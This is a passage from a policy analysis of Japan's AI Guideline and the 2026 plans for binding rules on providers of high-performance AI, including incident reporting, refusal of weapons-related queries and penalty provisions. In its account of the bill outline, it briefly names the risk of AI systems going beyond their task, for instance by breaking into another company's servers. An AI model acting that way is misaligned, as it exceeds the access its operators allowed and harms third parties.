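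Training data could also be a safety problem. In the first consultation, a commenter asked the government to call for the removal of child sexual abuse images from datasets, arguing that a text that mentioned only outputs might suggest that holding such images was acceptable. The Cabinet Office pointed to the passage on securing high-quality data but did not add the request. A company would still have to obey any law on such material, as the Guideline notes.

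For continuity, the company would plan what to back up, how to inform customers and how to restore the app after an outage. A short plan may be enough if the users are hobbyists, but an advertising agency with a deadline would need more. This item concerns system failure, so the company could satisfy it without planning how to withdraw a working model that had started to produce harmful pictures. The footnote on governance mentions responses when risks materialise but gives no details.

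The company would also stay in contact with illustrators, photographers and their organisations about its use of their work. It should try to share profits with them too if it has enough social influence. The Guideline doesn't define this by number of users or level of revenue, so the company could grow very large and still argue that the request did not apply to it.

### Government and citizens

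Under Part 3, national and local governments are to lead in using AI, publicise what they learn and offer developers chances to test products through public procurement. They are also to improve AI literacy throughout society, including among their own staff. When they develop or provide AI, the five matters in Part 2 apply to them as well.

The national government is also to keep the Guideline and other AI guidance under review. Ministries are to revise their other guidelines where necessary to make them consistent with the Guideline and easy to understand. The government will also try to clarify who is responsible when AI causes problems, drawing on court precedents. This could help companies more than another list of principles, since uncertainty about liability may put them off using AI. But the government has promised only to try, and there will be no precedents to draw on until cases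 reach the courts.

The guideline asks public bodies that use AI to manage its risks and to make the basis of their decisions clear as far as possible. One commenter warned that "as far as possible" would let officials plead technical limits, and asked for independent checks on government AI, but the phrase remained in the text. Another wanted a higher standard for the state than for companies, because the Japanese public trusts its administration and because officials planned to use AI in sensitive work such as suicide prevention. The Cabinet Office pointed to the accountability clause and set no higher standard. It accepted a related suggestion, replacing 利用 ("use") with the broader 活用 to show that the clause can also cover AI that public bodies develop or provide.

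Each ministry is to appoint an officer responsible for AI governance, and local governments are to make clear who is responsible. For generative AI, this largely restates a May 2025 government procurement guideline, which already provided for a chief AI officer in each ministry. For other kinds of AI, a footnote says only that naming someone is desirable where necessary.

Part 4 asks citizens to obey the law, try to learn how AI works, and understand the source and accuracy of the information it gives them. It also asks them not to use AI for unjust discrimination, abuse or spreading false information. The English version calls citizens "the primary users of AI", but the Japanese describes them only as among those who use it. Part 4 also asks citizens to make decisions under human judgement and responsibility. This is more demanding than the human-centricity element in Part 1, which reserves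 only decisions about the scope and conditions of AI use for people.

They should also use AI output in "socially and legally" appropriate ways. One commenter, who considered it unethical to train AI on works without permission, wrote that by this standard hardly any generative AI was fit to use, and asked for clear criteria. The government gave none, so what counts as socially appropriate remains a matter of opinion.

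### What the Guideline leaves out

The Guideline has no capability threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, above which a developer should do more, and no separate provisions for the most advanced models. Its nearest equivalent is the reference to great social influence, which applies only to profit sharing and isn't directly tied to what a model can do. The general request to respond according to risk should lead the developer of a powerful model to take more care, but the developer decides how much.

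Other guidance does single out advanced systems. The communications and economy ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (AI Guidelines for Business, Version 1.1, 2025) has a section for businesses involved with them. The Guideline also cites the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in a footnote as an example of the norms businesses should use, so developers of advanced systems have to look there for anything specific to them.

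The Guideline contains no request for companies to report incidents to the state and no other arrangement for collecting information about accidents. It does not define an incident, name an authority to notify or set a deadline. Developers use the Hiroshima framework, which the Guideline recommends, to report how they follow the code of conduct. At the Cabinet Office's expert panel, Naganuma proposed credit for voluntary disclosure and distinguished "black information" about accidents from "white information" about companies' transparency and efforts to reduce risk. The Guideline encourages companies to publish white information.

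The Guideline also omits chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Its safety item mentions cyberattacks, fraud and illegal acts in general, which is broad enough to include helping someone build a weapon. But it gives developers no specific reason to test for that danger, and the wording is the same for a small image app as for the most capable model in the world. By contrast, the outline that a Cabinet Office working group presented on 18 November 2026 would require providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report to the state if their systems could be used for cyberattacks, or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

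## The Guideline in use and the move towards binding rules in 2026

After the Headquarters adopted the Guideline, officials had to publicize it and bring older guidance into line with it. The health ministry sent hospitals a notice about it on 3 March 2026. On 31 March the communications and economy ministries issued version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business, their detailed guide for companies. The Cabinet Office wrote in its draft of the July Basic Plan that the government had prepared various guidelines consistent with the Guideline's aims.

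Version 1.2 was the first to define AI agents (systems that sense their surroundings and act on their own towards a goal) and physical AI (systems that use sensors and motors to move or handle things), according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026). The ministries warned that such systems might act in ways nobody intended or give attackers more targets. They advised companies to build in points for human judgement and to give agents as few permissions as possible. This advice makes the Guideline's request that people decide where and on what terms to use AI somewhat more concrete.

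It is much harder to tell whether companies follow the Guideline itself. The nearest figures are about a different document, the AI Guidelines for Business, and predate the Guideline, so they are not evidence of uptake. In a survey of member companies of five industry bodies in October and November 2025, 81% knew of the AI Guidelines for Business and 46% used them, up from 79% and 40% a year earlier. The ministries began a wider survey in October 2026, but it is also about the AI Guidelines for Business.

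The examples of use that companies gave a communications ministry panel that month were also about the detailed guide. LY Corporation, which runs the Line messaging app and Yahoo Japan, consults it when turning general principles into internal rules. ASPIC, an association of cloud service providers, used it to design a certification scheme that launched in 2026. Under the scheme, a third party checks what providers disclose about their generative AI, such as which model they use and whether they train it on customers' input. Under the Guideline, businesses should draw on other guidance, so a company that follows the detailed guide may well be doing much of what the Guideline recommends without having read the Guideline itself.

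The ministries plan to publish the next version in late March 2027. Their secretariat admitted that version 1.2 covered agents only in basic terms, and proposed listing separate tasks for developers, providers and users. To limit an agent's permissions, for example, the developer would restrict the data the model can access, the provider would restrict its tools, and the user would check regularly that the agent had stayed within its permissions. In December, the Japan Association of New Economy had objected to the Guideline's grouping of developers and providers together. The proposal would partly address that complaint, though in a different document. 日本時事新聞 doubted that small firms and local governments could manage all the tasks given to users.

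A separate working group is revising the guide's section on AI risks. It met three times between August and 26 October, but the secretariat's papers for all three meetings are not public, as 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026) noted.

### What the July Basic Plan changed

On 14 July 2026, less than seven months after adopting the first Basic Plan, the Cabinet replaced it. The Cabinet Office explained in the draft that AI had changed considerably in half a year, and that agents could now plan a task, carry it out, check the result and correct it. The office expected great benefits from this, but also warned of failures that spread from one system to another, unclear responsibility and cyberattacks that AI carries out on its own.

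The December plan had listed the Guideline as a task for ministries. By July the Cabinet Office was describing both the Guideline and the strengthening of AISI as completed. The new tasks include rules for public bodies that use agents and guidance on how the law applies when AI infringes people's rights. The plan cites the 19 December 2025 version of the Guideline and mentions no amendment.

The plan could lead to a revision of the Guideline in two ways. The Headquarters is to collect information on technical trends, incidents and test results, and set up a system that prompts ministries to check and revise their own rules and guidelines. The government is also to reconsider the 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, on which the Guideline's ten elements draw. If it rewrites those principles, it will have good reason to review the elements.

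Under the plan, the government is to conduct its inquiries under Article 16 of the AI Act in a more agile way. It is also to review the Act and related systems "actively and constantly" to respond better to the risks of high-performance AI. This goes further than the review clause in the Act's supplementary provisions, which requires changes only if the government finds them necessary.

A consultation on the plan from 19 to 23 June drew 8,774 comments, 8,621 of them from individuals. In its summary of the results, *「人工知能基本計画（素案）」に対する意見募集結果概要*, the Cabinet Office answered a request for stronger protection of human rights by pointing to the Guideline and promising to work on its operation, but gave no details. Another commenter found the measures against deepfakes and infringement less concrete than those for promoting AI, and wanted legislation to at least keep pace with adoption. The office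 replied by citing the promised review of the Act.

Other commenters asked how anyone would know whether the policy worked. One proposed tracking how many days it takes to remove harmful content, how often the same harm recurs and how businesses respond at each stage from training to distribution. The office replied that it would monitor progress against suitable benchmarks, but did not name any. The government would learn more about the Guideline's effect from the proposed figures than from awareness surveys, although it could not use them to separate the Guideline's influence from that of other laws and policies.

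The government made some progress on liability, which it had promised in the Guideline to try to clarify. By June it had published a handbook on civil liability for the use of AI. One commenter complained that the handbook relied on too few cases to guide a company designing a new service, and the Cabinet Office agreed to collect and analyse more.

### Inquiries without a duty to answer

In an outline dated 18 November, a Cabinet Office working group reported that some businesses had not cooperated with the government's inquiries under Article 16, which rely on voluntary cooperation. The group did not identify the businesses or the inquiries. The government had begun looking into X's chatbot Grok in January over sexualised images, but the outline gives no grounds for concluding that X was among the businesses that did not cooperate.

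The group also gave no totals, so the refusals could be a few exceptions or a large share of the companies approached. The refusals do not show that these companies disregard the Guideline, because a company could test its models carefully and still refuse to hand over the results. They do show that the duty to cooperate under Article 7 is weak, since a company can ignore an Article 16 inquiry without penalty.

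At the working group's first meeting, on 28 October, members had already discussed the limits of Article 16. The minutes, which do not name speakers, record the view that voluntary information gathering works only in some areas, and that the law might now need to require some disclosure (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*, 2026). A member also pointed out that Article 16 assumes an infringement of rights has already happened, and asked whether the state could demand a report when an infringement was only likely. This gap is important for a model that might help someone carry out a large attack, because an inquiry after the event would come too late.

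### The working group's review

In their interim report of February 2025, the AI Strategy Council and its study group had already advised the government to combine laws with guidelines and to keep studying the system after putting the first measures in place. The working group now took up this further study. Its chair is George Shishido (宍戸常寿), a professor at the University of Tokyo, and its seven members include Naoto Ikegai and Miho Naganuma, who had questioned during the expert panel's discussion how the Guideline would work in practice.

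On 11 November the secretariat presented a scheme for deciding where Japan needs hard law:

| | Specified serious risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a set level of performance | Strong need for new legal duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

It also distinguished providers of AI services from users, arguing that criminal law and industry-specific statutes already deal with much misuse by users, while no existing law properly covers providers. It proposed requiring providers to take safety measures and report to the state, which could issue recommendations and, where necessary, orders backed by penalties.

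NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave evidence that day. According to 日本時事新聞's account of the Cabinet Office papers, Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government oversight limited to developers of the most advanced models. It suggested that the law require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to be valid in several countries, and asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards any legal duty. That last proposal would give a place in binding law to a voluntary framework that the Guideline already recommends.

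Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases a model. It wanted any incident reporting to fit existing rules on cyber incidents and be limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. Companies would then not have to report many near misses, but the government would learn less from such events. Google wanted safety standards to apply to every business, whatever its size or country of origin, and whether or not it publishes its model weights, the numerical settings that determine how a model behaves.

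SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the state to request only the information it needs and to protect trade secrets. The company was also concerned that rules that did not cover services run from abroad would put the burden on companies taking precautions in Japan.

The outline that followed on 18 November contains much of what the companies had asked for, including protection of secrets, consistency with foreign rules and no duplicate reporting. The Cabinet Office working group rejected regulation of AI development or use as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting AI. It wanted legal duties only for risks that existing law could not handle: misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society.

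A company would be covered if its AI was capable enough to play a central part in causing such harm and reached a certain level of use in Japan. Foreign services that met both conditions would be covered too. The group considered leaving out specialised services whose design makes them low-risk. It was also reluctant to impose the same duties on a company that merely builds another provider's AI into its product, since the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

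The outline does not set the level of performance. According to a comparison prepared for the group, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU AI Act if its computation reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while laws in California and some other US states use 10<sup>26</sup>. A member objected at the first meeting that the amount of computation needed would fall, so Japan would have to measure capabilities as well. A fixed number is easier for a company to check in advance, but it may not cover a smaller model that has become just as dangerous.

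### The bill outline of 27 November

On 27 November, the government outlined an amendment bill at a meeting of the working group. It aims to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). According to Jiji, the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Until the Diet passes an amendment, the Act of 2025 applies unchanged.

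According to a report by the news agency Kyodo, relayed by the Chinese site IT Home, the safety measures would include requiring providers to make their systems refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons. Providers would also have to prevent their systems from going beyond their task, for instance by breaking into another company's servers, and report serious accidents. The penalties would not apply to people who use AI.

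A provider would face a penalty only if it disobeyed a government order. If the government judged a provider's measures inadequate, it would first recommend improvements, then issue an order if the provider ignored the recommendation. The working group had called this an "indirect" penalty, because having weak safeguards would not in itself break the criminal provisions.

The penalties for failing to report are less clear. In its explanation, the Cabinet Office working group justified penalties for refusing an official request for information, but its list of the law's contents also includes a duty to report serious harm and penalties for breaching reporting duties in general. A company that did not report an accident might therefore face a penalty even if nobody had asked about it. The wording of the bill will have to settle this.

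Only Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on a small technology site, gives the size of the penalties. He reported fines of up to 100 million yen, prison terms of up to a year, inspections of companies' premises, and submission of the bill to the Diet in 2027. Neither Jiji's report nor the relayed Kyodo report contains these figures, so they need confirmation. Faisal also wrote that the government could publish the names of companies that did not comply with recommendations or orders. If the bill includes this, it will give the government an express power that the present Act lacks.

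### What remains for the Guideline

Most AI and most of its risks would stay outside the new duties. The Cabinet Office working group considered it inappropriate to cover all AI risks in one general law, and wanted existing statutes and guidelines to continue to handle problems in particular fields. These would therefore still cover discrimination in hiring, false images, careless handling of personal data and disputes over training data. The government told commenters in June that it was preparing further soft law on related subjects, including a code of principles on intellectual property and transparency, and guidelines on the unauthorised imitation of actors' voices.

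The foreign image app described earlier would probably fall outside the bill, because a tool that only makes pictures is unlikely to play a central part in a cyberattack or terrorism. Its provider would still have only the Guideline and existing law to follow. The developer of a highly capable general model would have statutory duties on safety and incidents, but would still use the Guideline for matters such as explaining where its training data came from or planning for an outage.

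The bill would therefore fill some of the Guideline's largest gaps, including incident reporting and weapons-related misuse, without replacing it. The Headquarters may still need to amend the Guideline so that companies can tell which requests are voluntary and which repeat a legal duty.

### The arguments over soft law

Supporters of soft law value its speed. The ministries have revised the AI Guidelines for Business three times since April 2024, and the Headquarters can change the Guideline without waiting for the Diet. But quick revision helps only if companies follow the new text, and none of the revisions let the state obtain information from a company that refused to provide it. A statute need not be much slower to update on technical points if the Diet fixes the duties and leaves the performance threshold to rules the government can update.

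Some members of the working group also feared that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a law applied to them, and one warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI legislation. The concern about uncertainty is a better reason to define a law's scope clearly than to prefer the Guideline, which businesses had also found vague. A law with a clear threshold could give most companies more certainty, because they would know that it did not apply to them.

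Critics of the voluntary system can now point to the businesses that did not cooperate. The companies least willing to answer questions may be the ones the government most needs to hear from, and further guidance will not make them more willing. Defenders can reply that the outline records failures by only some businesses, and that compulsory reporting could make others share no more than the law demands. The proposed sequence of recommendation, order and penalty partly meets this concern, because a company can still cooperate before the state compels it to. The sequence does not help with an attack already under way, and members raised emergency orders and immediate penalties as possible responses to such attacks.

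Voluntary rules can also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for precautions that their competitors skip. A statute would remove this disadvantage only if Japan could enforce it abroad. Members warned on 28 October that the burden would otherwise fall mainly on domestic firms, and by mid-November the group had not yet worked out how to make foreign providers comply. Enforcement is also difficult for models with public weights, because anyone can run a copy and the government may not be able to find out who developed it.
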